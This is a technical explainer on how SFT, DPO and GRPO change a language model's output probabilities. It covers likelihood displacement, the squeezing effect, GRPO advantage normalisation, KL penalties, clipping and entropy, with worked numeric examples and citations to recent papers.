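This happens because the network scores each token by multiplying the context's hidden vector by that token's unembedding vector. If the hidden vector is a single number, h, and the unembeddings are −1 for No, −2 for Never and +1 for Yes, then the logit of No exceeds that of Never by h. Training with DPO to prefer No over Never therefore raises h. If h rises by 2, the three logits change by −2, −4 and +2, and starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.225, 0.006 and 0.769. No is now much more likely relative to Never than before, but Yes has become the most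 likely answer.

Razin and colleagues proved the general version for a simplified model in which training can adjust each hidden vector freely. A token gains more when its unembedding aligns more closely with the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction removes what their unembeddings have in common, and the remainder can point in almost any direction.

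For longer responses, they derived a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). It sums the hidden vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This is the gradient condition above with hidden vectors in place of gradients. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference data set, by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in those with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the losses. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, so the score measures more than similarity in the ordinary sense.

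### The squeezing effect

Displacement means that the chosen response loses probability, but the term doesn't specify where that probability goes. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposed an answer based on what happens when training pushes one response's probability down without pushing another's up.

Pushing down an output's probability is an SFT update on that output in reverse. Pushing down D lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the logits of A, B and C by their probabilities, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. Pushing down A works the same way.

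| Answer | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.579 | 0.324 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.433 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.122 | 0.186 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.056 |

D's probability started at only 0.05, but A's rises by 0.079, so part of A's gain comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that in a simple softmax classifier, pushing down one output lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and this trend is stronger when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with. Pushing down A, the most likely answer, raises the probability of all the others.

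If both responses in a pair are outcomes of the same softmax, the upward push on the chosen one cancels these side effects exactly, which is why only two logits moved in the earlier table. The cancellation fails once the responses have diverged, because the later tokens of the rejected response follow a different context from those of the chosen one, and in that context the training only pushes the rejected tokens down.

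To test this in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained several small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many responses, including rephrasings that the models never trained on. During DPO, all the tracked responses became less likely, and rephrasings of rejected responses fell faster than those of chosen ones. The lost probability moved to the most likely tokens. To measure this, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's top-rated token at each position of the chosen response. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), this sum rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from about −130 to −90.

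Those top tokens may not form a response that the model would ever generate, because each was predicted from the preceding tokens of the chosen response rather than from the other top tokens. The measurement is direct evidence that next-token distributions became much more peaked, but only indirect evidence of what the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this peakedness may explain the repeated phrases people see after preference training.

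The proposed remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, then run DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushes their probabilities down. With ChatGPT as judge, the model trained this way won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary pipeline before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, it won 47% and 60%.

### What later work confirmed and changed

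Later papers have reproduced the basic observations. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* reports them for three small coding models, where chosen programs lost probability even when SFT came before DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, probability concentrated on confident outputs, and responses that were already unlikely fell disproportionately.

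*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the squeezing analysis from the most likely output to all outputs. Negative pushes make the model's error grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply. The paper corrects for this by computing the gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this kind of correction raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the probability of the most confident response from growing.

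The one-token experiments show that displacement can occur where squeezing predicts the opposite, although Luo and colleagues treat the two as the same effect. Before DPO, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen token "Yes" a probability of 0.99. Squeezing should have raised this further, because it moves probability from the rejected token "No" to the most likely remaining token, but it fell to 0.03. Ren and Sutherland's proof assumes that the hidden vectors stay fixed, whereas in a real network they change during training.

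On-policy data may reduce squeezing, but they don't prevent displacement when the two responses in a pair are too similar. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that DPO often works better on a model's own responses because the model already gives them higher probability, so lowering that probability causes less squeezing. This is a sensible reading of the table above. But Razin and colleagues produced their worst practical failure with pairs that the starting model had generated.

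If SFT has already fitted the chosen responses perfectly, their average log-probability is as high as it can get, and any further change lowers it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a different, more general argument that DPO must lower this average because the average log-ratio to the reference model equals minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. The conclusion doesn't follow for other reference models, and C's rise from 0.15 to 0.492 is a counterexample. The argument does fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that the decline gets worse when SFT runs for longer before DPO.

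Gradient measurements support the shared-parameter explanation. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a Llama 3 model after SFT, the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. In those pairs, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, though not necessarily by enough to outweigh DPO's upward push on the chosen response.

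Some of the overlap comes from common tokens. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 token types, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, made up 55.1% of all response tokens in a widely used human preference dataset. Fragments containing only frequent tokens predicted which response people preferred barely better than chance (51.7% agreement, against 50%). Leaving these tokens out of the margin made the chosen and rejected gradients less alike at every checkpoint they measured. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 49.7% to 52.8%.

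### When displacement does harm

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless to users, for example when the probability moves to a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where many different responses are acceptable, so displacement there is probably harmless much of the time.

In mathematics, few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct one is likely to move to a mistake. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this when discussing earlier findings that DPO tends to degrade mathematics and reasoning. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* makes a similar distinction within programming. Moving probability away from a program that passes every test gains nothing, whereas a program preferred for its speed might lose probability to an even faster one. That improvement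 depends on the model already favouring the faster program, because the squeezing effect amplifies whatever was most likely.

The clearest case of harm is in safety training, where DPO made two models refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues wanted the models, which already refused most such requests, to refuse more. They sampled two responses per prompt from each model and labelled refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal over another, as in the "No over Never" example. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts.

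### Keeping the chosen response likely

The most direct remedy is to choose better preference pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the harm returned when they kept more. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less.

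In the gradient formula, the SFT term adds a multiple of ‖g_w‖², which always pushes up the probability of the chosen response. The DPO term shrinks as the margin grows because it is multiplied by σ(−m), but the SFT term has no such factor. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* weights the two terms adaptively, giving SFT most of the weight while the chosen response is unlikely and shifting towards DPO as it becomes likely.

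Another option, DPO-Shift, changes the margin by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1. If both log-ratios fall to −10, the ordinary margin stays at 0, but with f = 0.75 it becomes −2.5β, so the loss penalises a joint decline. The formula for the chosen response becomes ‖g_w‖² − f × g_w · g_l. Yang and colleagues proved that for one step this helps the chosen response exactly when the weighted gradients overlap on average, though it usually makes the margin smaller. They recommend an f close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

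Limiting the margin does not prevent displacement, because both log-ratios can fall while the difference between them stays bounded. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO, a variant of DPO whose squared loss gives the margin a finite target.

Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one whose minimum lies at the reference probability instead of at 37% of it. Their loss, SquaredPO, behaves like DPO with a β that grows for any response that loses probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch and 34.7% after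 four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. The two were about equal on standard benchmarks after one epoch, so SquaredPO mainly protects against training too long.

Weakening the push against rejected responses may have a drawback. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO update and found that the negative half had a useful influence on out-of-distribution prompts later in training. This influence may partly explain why DPO can generalise better than SFT. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that also process images, attributes squeezing to poorly regulated pushes against rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. If that is right, damping those pushes would help more than weakening all of them.

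Other outputs can get worse even when the chosen responses keep their probability. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token and an added SFT term. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as under the reference model, and at least 96% of the margin came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. Accuracy at extracting fields from filings barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.0%, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task absent from the preference pairs, fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Partway through training, about a fifth of the answers to the sorting task were invalid, and many of these were invented category names in the correct capital-letter format. Yuan did not test a version without the SFT term, so the damage could come from the push against rejected responses,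 the push towards chosen ones, or the SFT term itself.

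## What group-relative policy optimisation does to probabilities

In the simplest case, DPO raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount. GRPO learns from responses the model has just generated, so how much it changes a response's logit depends on how often the model already produces that response. The probabilities of two equally good answers can therefore diverge under GRPO.

### One update

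*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The established method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each reward with the group's average instead.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses. A reward model or a checking program gives each response a score rᵢ, and the rescaled advantage is:

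Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and each wrong response would have −0.38.

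Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training also reinforces a mistaken step in a solution that happens to end correctly. For each token, GRPO then computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability under π_old, the frozen copy of the model that generated the group:

ρ = π(token | earlier text) / π_old(token | earlier text)

token's contribution = the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

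Here "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. GRPO averages the contributions over the tokens of each response and then over the group, subtracts β times a KL penalty if the recipe has one, and updates the parameters to increase the result.

At the first step after sampling, the model still equals π_old. Every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient for each token is A × ∇ log π. This is the SFT update on the model's own responses, with a weight of +1.73 on the correct ones and −0.58 on the wrong ones. Because the advantages cancel, the reward part of the objective is zero at this point, whatever the rewards were. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warn against using the loss to measure progress.

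If all eight responses have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no reward gradient, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives. This happens in about 1% of groups for a prompt that the model solves 45% of the time, and in 85% of groups for a prompt that it solves 2% of the time. *DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these uniform groups make up a large share of all groups during training. Some recipes, including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), filter them out.

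The remaining groups are a skewed sample, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a bias in the advantages they produce. At a success rate of 2%, a mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 0.125. A correct response is therefore at most 0.875 above the group mean, although it is 0.98 above the true mean. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

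### The average push on four answers

One group is noisy, so the effect on the distribution is easier to see in the average over many groups. Leave out the division and the clipping for now, and let each answer have its own logit. Sampling an answer y′ then moves the logits as an SFT step on y′ would, multiplied by the advantage of y′. Averaged over samples, with r̄ for the model's average reward:

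average push on y = π(y)(r(y) − r̄) − π(y) × [average of r(y′) − r̄] = π(y)(r(y) − r̄)

The bracket is zero because r̄ is the average of the rewards. For the four-answer prompt, r̄ is 0.45. Using the sampled group's mean instead of r̄ multiplies all four pushes by the same factor, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. The table shows the results of taking full-size steps of this average push, alongside the tilted distribution.

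| Answer | Start | First push on logit | After 1 step | After 5 steps | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.50 | −0.225 | 0.414 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
| B, right | 0.30 | +0.165 | 0.367 | 0.602 | 0.572 |
| C, right | 0.15 | +0.083 | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.286 |
| D, wrong | 0.05 | −0.023 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

B and C earn the same reward, but B's logit rises twice as fast at first because the model samples B twice as often. B starts 2 times as likely as C and is 3.2 times as likely after five steps, whereas tilting would keep the ratio at 2. C's probability peaks at 0.193 after the fourth step and then starts to fall, even though C is correct and its logit is still rising, because B's logit is rising faster.

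### Drift between equally rewarded answers

Subtracting the two pushes gives the speed of this drift:

change in log [π(B)/π(C)] = (1 − r̄) × (π(B) − π(C))

The gap between B and C widens faster the wider it already is, and more slowly as wrong answers become rare. The objective is the total probability of right answers, regardless of how it is divided among them. But raising B's logit slightly adds twice as much to that total as raising C's by the same amount, so gradient ascent raises B's logit more.

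Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for GRPO without a KL penalty. They also prove that once a model gives only correct answers, every division of probability among those answers is equally optimal, from an even split to a single answer. In a small simulation with three correct answers, where they could observe the full distribution, probability concentrated on the correct answer that was most likely at the start. When the three started equally likely, the one that chance favoured in the early samples came to dominate.

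Correct answers can also lose probability because they are rare. If a response has a probability well below one over the group size, most groups don't contain it, and it loses probability whenever training raises the probability of the responses they do contain. Lochab and colleagues describe this loss as irreversible below that threshold, which is slightly too strong. A response with a probability of 1% still appears in 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64, and if it is correct, training pushes its probability up each time it appears.

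The calculation with one logit per answer also leaves out shared parameters, which caused likelihood displacement in DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* reports a similar effect in GRPO, where correct responses become only slightly more likely during training, or even less likely. The paper attributes this to penalising all tokens of a wrong response equally, including those that resemble parts of correct responses. Its remedy reduces the penalty on the tokens that contribute most to the effect.

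### With and without a KL penalty

With an exact KL penalty and undivided rewards, the objective has a single optimum, the tilted distribution. The penalty subtracts a term from each reward that depends on how far the response has moved from the reference model:

average push on y = π(y) × [s(y) − average of s], where s(y) = r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y))

If training starts from the reference model, the extra term is zero at first, so B still gains on C in the first step. After the five steps in the table, the push without a penalty would be +0.125 on B and +0.040 on C. Adding a penalty with β = 0.5 at that point changes these to −0.003 and +0.043, so C begins to gain on B. The two pushes stop only when B is again twice as likely as C.

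*DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL penalty for each sampled token as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. This estimate averages to the intended KL(π‖π_ref), but its gradient on a fresh sample, (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ log π, averages to the gradient of the divergence in the other order, KL(π_ref‖π). In the four-answer example with β = 0.5 and undivided rewards, the final probabilities of A to D become 0.194, 0.524, 0.262 and 0.019. Wrong answers keep more probability than under the tilted distribution, but B and C still keep their ratio. Multiplying the estimate by ρ before differentiating gives the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Fontana and colleagues list this form for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from the same company.

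*DeepSeekMath* set the penalty coefficient β to 0.04. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution would multiply the odds of a right answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so a penalty of this size hardly limits how rare wrong answers can become. It still determines how the optimum divides probability among right answers, although a weak penalty corrects drift from that division more slowly. The paper also describes an iterative version that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, which makes any earlier drift part of the new reference.

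Many recipes now drop the KL penalty by setting β to zero. Of the ten GRPO-style methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, four have a KL penalty in their formula, one has an entropy term instead, and five have neither. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the four, Dr. GRPO, with β = 0 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep a model close to the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a program checking answers against fixed rules has no such limit. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. According to *Reasoning Curriculum*, it also encourages exploration. Some recent methods, including *C-GRPO* (2026), keep the penalty.

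The argument about rule-based rewards holds for correctness, but it doesn't cover how probability is divided among correct answers. The KL penalty is the only term in the GRPO objective that favours one division over another. Without it, an optimum could put all the probability on B, put it all on C or split it evenly, and the result depends on the starting model, the sampling noise and the stopping time. The exploration argument is weaker for the same reason. Removing the penalty lets a model move further from its starting point, but it also removes the only term that would restore C's probability after it falls.

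### Easy and hard prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which responses in a group gain and which lose. It multiplies all the advantages in the group by the same number, so it changes how much one prompt counts relative to another. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the model answers a prompt correctly. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of p. With the division and a very large group, it follows

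∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Each prompt therefore has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Real groups are much smaller, and the paper's formula for finite groups gives weights that vary less with p. The last column of the table shows the weight for a group of eight multiplied by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with the log-odds of a right answer.

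| Chance of success, p | Weight, very large group | Weight, group of 8 | Push on log-odds, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.209 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.464 |

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias, and Dr. GRPO removes the division that causes it. The bias is modest in groups of eight, where a prompt with a 1% success rate counts 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate, compared with 5 times in the idealised formula. The model's probabilities still change most on prompts of medium difficulty. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that prompts on which the model has nearly converged come to dominate the batch. The table gives little support for this when rewards are correct-or-incorrect and groups are small.

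Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting over another. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning roughly follows the gradient of log p, so its weight is about 1/p and it favours hard prompts over easy ones, whereas GRPO treats the two alike. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning also starts from log p. For a single prompt, all these objectives rank models the same way. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them, so the weighting matters when prompts compete for the same parameters or training stops early.

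When outcomes are random, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the optimum. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of uncertain events. Models trained with ordinary GRPO became extremely overconfident, while those trained with PPO, or with GRPO without the division, stayed well calibrated. To see how this can happen, suppose an event occurs 70% of the time and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Half of each group predicts 0.70 and the other half predicts 0.99. When the event occurs, 0.99 scores 0.35 more. When it doesn't, 0.99 scores 3.4 less, so 0.70 is better on average. But after the division, the better prediction always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their scores. The prediction of 0.99 therefore gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the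 time, so training favours it.

AdamW, the optimiser used in most GRPO training, adds another rescaling by dividing each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that with this rescaling and no KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant has almost no effect on training. AdamW cannot cancel a factor that differs between prompts in the same batch, so the weights in the table still matter. *C-GRPO* instead gives all prompts the same divisor, a standard deviation computed over the whole batch.

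With a KL penalty, the scale of the advantages matters. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that rescaling a group's advantages preserves the direction of its reward gradient, but can change the direction of the full gradient, which includes a penalty with a fixed β. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward, so the same β restrains a model less on very easy and very hard prompts than on prompts of medium difficulty.

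### Response length and shared openings

GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this reinforces short correct responses more per token than long ones, and penalises long wrong responses less per token than short ones. They argue that this partly explains why responses, especially incorrect ones, grow longer during training. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

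Fontana and colleagues show that the same division by response length affects tokens that several responses share. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so without the division, the pushes on an opening shared by every response would cancel. Suppose a group has one correct response of 100 tokens, with an advantage of +1, and one wrong response of 400 tokens, with an advantage of −1. Each shared opening token gets a push of 1/100 − 1/400 = +0.0075. If the lengths were swapped, the push would be −0.0075. The model would become more or less likely to use that opening purely because of the response lengths, which would change the probability of every response that begins with it.

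### Clipping and rare tokens

Clipping matters when a recipe makes several updates on the same group, because the model then moves away from π_old. It had no role in the *DeepSeekMath* run, which made one update per group. According to *ProAS* (2026), clipping removes a token's gradient only when the advantage is positive and ρ exceeds 1 + ε, or when the advantage is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. A token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction to the one its advantage favours keeps its gradient, however far ρ is from 1.

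Because the limit applies to a ratio, it allows rare tokens only small absolute increases in probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 loses its upward gradient once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. Rare tokens also reach the limit after a smaller increase in their logits. Raising a token's logit by 0.2 multiplies a probability of 0.01 by 1.22, exceeding the limit, but multiplies 0.5 by only 1.10 and 0.9 by 1.02.

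Statistics from DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, support this. The tokens affected by clipping typically had probabilities of no more than about 0.15, according to figures cited in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged, so rare tokens in correct responses can gain more probability before clipping removes their gradient.

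Clipping is also not a strict limit, because AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and continues to move the parameters after the current gradient has vanished. Fontana and colleagues calculate that, with common settings, the first step after clipping takes effect is still about 92% as large as the last step before it, and the fifth about 66%. These figures assume that clipping removes the whole gradient. In practice it removes the gradient of only some tokens, so the true overshoot could be larger or smaller. Fontana and colleagues also note that GRPO converges even when each group gets only one update and clipping never acts, and suggest that dropping clipping altogether deserves study.

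### Why entropy can fall

Wang and colleagues ask how one update changes the entropy H of a single next-token distribution. They give each token k a score:

S_k = p_k (H + log p_k)

Raising only that token's logit by a small amount δ changes the entropy by −δ × S_k. The score S_k is positive when p_k is greater than e^(−H). If the four answers are treated as tokens, H is 1.142 in natural logarithms and the threshold e^(−H) is 0.319. Raising A's logit therefore narrows the distribution, and raising any of the others widens it.

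A GRPO update on a sampled token moves the other logits as well, which brings in the average of the scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

change in H ≈ −(learning rate × ρ × advantage) × (S_k − average S)

| Token | Probability | S | S − average S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.224 | +0.139 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.019 | −0.104 |
| C | 0.15 | −0.113 | −0.198 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.093 | −0.178 |

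Under on-policy sampling, the model draws each token as often as its probability dictates, so the average of the last column is 0.5 × 0.139 − 0.3 × 0.104 − 0.15 × 0.198 − 0.05 × 0.178 = 0. This holds for every distribution, because the column consists of scores minus their own average. It may seem to imply that GRPO leaves entropy unchanged on average, but the change in entropy is this factor multiplied by the advantage, and the advantage differs from token to token. The average of the product is a covariance:

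average change in H ≈ −learning rate × covariance of the advantage with (S − average S)

Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages tend to be the likely ones. Using undivided advantages, the average change in entropy would be −0.070 times the learning rate if A were the only right answer, but it is +0.061 times the learning rate in the running example, where A is wrong. In the five-step calculation above, entropy rises from 1.65 to 1.71 bits after the first step, then falls to 1.51 bits by the fifth as B becomes the most likely answer and keeps gaining probability.

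Wang and colleagues measured the batch version of this covariance during training and found that it mostly predicted a fall in entropy. They attribute this to models making mistakes more often when they choose less likely tokens. Clipping can add to the decline, because rewarding a rare token usually raises entropy and the upper limit blocks those updates. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it blocks updates that would make rare tokens in wrong responses even rarer.

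The theory was tested by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems while keeping only some of the token updates. In correct responses, keeping only the updates for tokens with positive S lowered entropy, and keeping only those for tokens with negative S raised it. In wrong responses, the effects reversed. The batch average of S − average S was about a thousandth the size of the average of S, close to the predicted value of zero.

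They also tried ignoring the tokens with the most extreme scores in wrong responses, which slowed the fall in entropy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, average accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 16.9% for ordinary GRPO. Pass@32 was 56.7%, compared with 50.0%, a difference of two problems. Gains in average accuracy on three other models were mostly below one percentage point.

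The theory describes small steps and treats each token's distribution separately, without a KL penalty or shared parameters. It also applies to individual tokens, whereas B and C are whole responses that the model can drift between. If B and C were two ways of solving a problem, a model could keep its token entropy high by varying the wording and still use B's method every time.

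## Whether likelihood training reshapes and preference training reweights

SFT, DPO and GRPO all push the log-probabilities of particular responses up or down, so one formula covers all three updates:

update = average over responses y of weight(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

| Method | Where the responses come from | Weight | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | 1 | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | No |
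| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | βσ(−m) if chosen, −βσ(−m) if rejected | Yes, for every rejected response |
| GRPO | The current model | The advantage, A | Yes, for below-average responses |

The GRPO entry describes the first update after sampling, without a KL penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) includes the penalty in the weight.

*DeepSeekMath* compared the methods this way when it introduced GRPO. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derived a general version of the formula, and *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) added DPO to it. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) also covers online DPO, which ranks new responses from the model and pairs the best with the worst.

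The formula describes one update step, and methods that share it can still produce different models. *S-GRPO* (2026), for example, presents SFT as GRPO with a group of one. In standard GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of one, because the only score equals the group average and the advantage is zero. The derivation therefore replaces the advantage with a fixed reward of 1 and the sampled response with the given answer, which removes the two features that distinguish GRPO from SFT. The derivation also relies on an approximation that holds only while the model stays close to its state before the update.

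*Towards a Unified View* concludes that SFT and reinforcement learning can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict" because both serve a common objective, the expected reward plus a term for staying close to the demonstrations. But the two parts of that objective can still conflict. If 10% of the demonstrations give the same wrong answer, the SFT term is optimised by giving that answer a probability of 10%, and the reward term by giving it a probability of zero.

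### Who makes the claim

Put exactly, the claim is that likelihood training takes a model to a distribution set by the data, while preference training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that reflects how good the response is:

π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × w(y) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The claim has no clear single origin, and the papers closest to it make narrower statements. Erata and colleagues write that DPO "reweights existing modes and does not create new ones". They offer this as an untested hypothesis about a reference model that makes nearly the same choice every time, and add that preference training can also raise entropy.

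*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, as "reweighting toward higher-reward outcomes", whereas SFT may pull the model towards a distant distribution. But the paper distinguishes methods by whether their data is on-policy or offline, not by whether they train on preferences or likelihood. In its experiments, an offline preference method related to DPO behaved like SFT, and SFT on the model's own fresh correct answers behaved like GRPO.

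### Any change is a reweighting

A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a language model gives every possible response one too. The factor w(y), which is the new probability divided by the old one, therefore always exists. In the earlier example, five SFT steps on C multiplied the probability of A by 0.15, B by 0.22, C by 5.6 and D by 0.44. In this loosest sense SFT also reweights, so the claim doesn't distinguish it from preference training.

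*Preference learning made easy* (2025) writes the targets of several preference objectives, and of SFT on preferred responses, as the starting model times a tilt. For SFT, the tilt is the average chance that a response beats another one sampled from the starting model. Suppose someone samples two answers to the four-answer prompt, keeps the better one, and breaks ties with a coin flip. The kept answers are A 27.5% of the time, B 46.5%, C 23.25% and D 2.75%. SFT on them would leave B exactly twice as likely as C. One round of this training can at most double any answer's probability, because the chance of winning a comparison is at most 1.

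### Stricter versions of the claim

The claim is trivial unless it restricts w(y) or how training arrives at it. The table tests four possible restrictions, assuming training runs for a long time.

| Property | SFT on outside demonstrations | DPO on fixed pairs | GRPO, no KL penalty | GRPO, exact KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end point depends on the starting model | No | Yes | Yes | Only through the reference model |
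| Equally good responses keep their ratio | No | Only if DPO reaches the tilted distribution | No | Yes |
| Rare kinds of response stay rare | No | Not if the pairs include them | Mostly | Mostly, though the optimum may differ |
| The loss fixes ratios but not levels | No, it fixes levels | Yes, if comparisons are incomplete | No, it fixes one total | No, it fixes levels |

The evidence that comes closest to supporting the claim concerns how much the result of training depends on the starting model. Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of a Llama model, which chose the Democratic majority's answer over the Republican majority's at rates from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even balance at some training mixture with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. When the later training included GRPO, some of the starting models did not reach an even balance at any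 mixture.

DPO depends on the starting model through its reference model. GRPO without a KL penalty depends on the starting model because it influences which of many optima training reaches. SFT that stops early also depends on the starting model, so in practice the methods differ in how much they depend on it.

"Reweighting" most naturally suggests that equally good responses stay in the same proportion to each other, and the claim that preference training reweights is weakest on this point. The tilted distribution preserves these proportions exactly. But DPO on the single pair "C over A" took B from twice as likely as C to 0.6 times as likely, although B and C are both correct, because B was not in the pair.

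GRPO without a KL penalty moves B and C apart in the other direction. With exact averages and very small steps, B is about 19 times as likely as C when the model reaches 99% accuracy. If training continues indefinitely, all the probability goes to B.

A theorem in *RL's Razor* appears to rule this out. It states that with right-or-wrong rewards, policy gradient training converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting model, as measured by KL(π‖π_start). For the four answers, that policy gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third, with a divergence of 0.80. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of 1.20.

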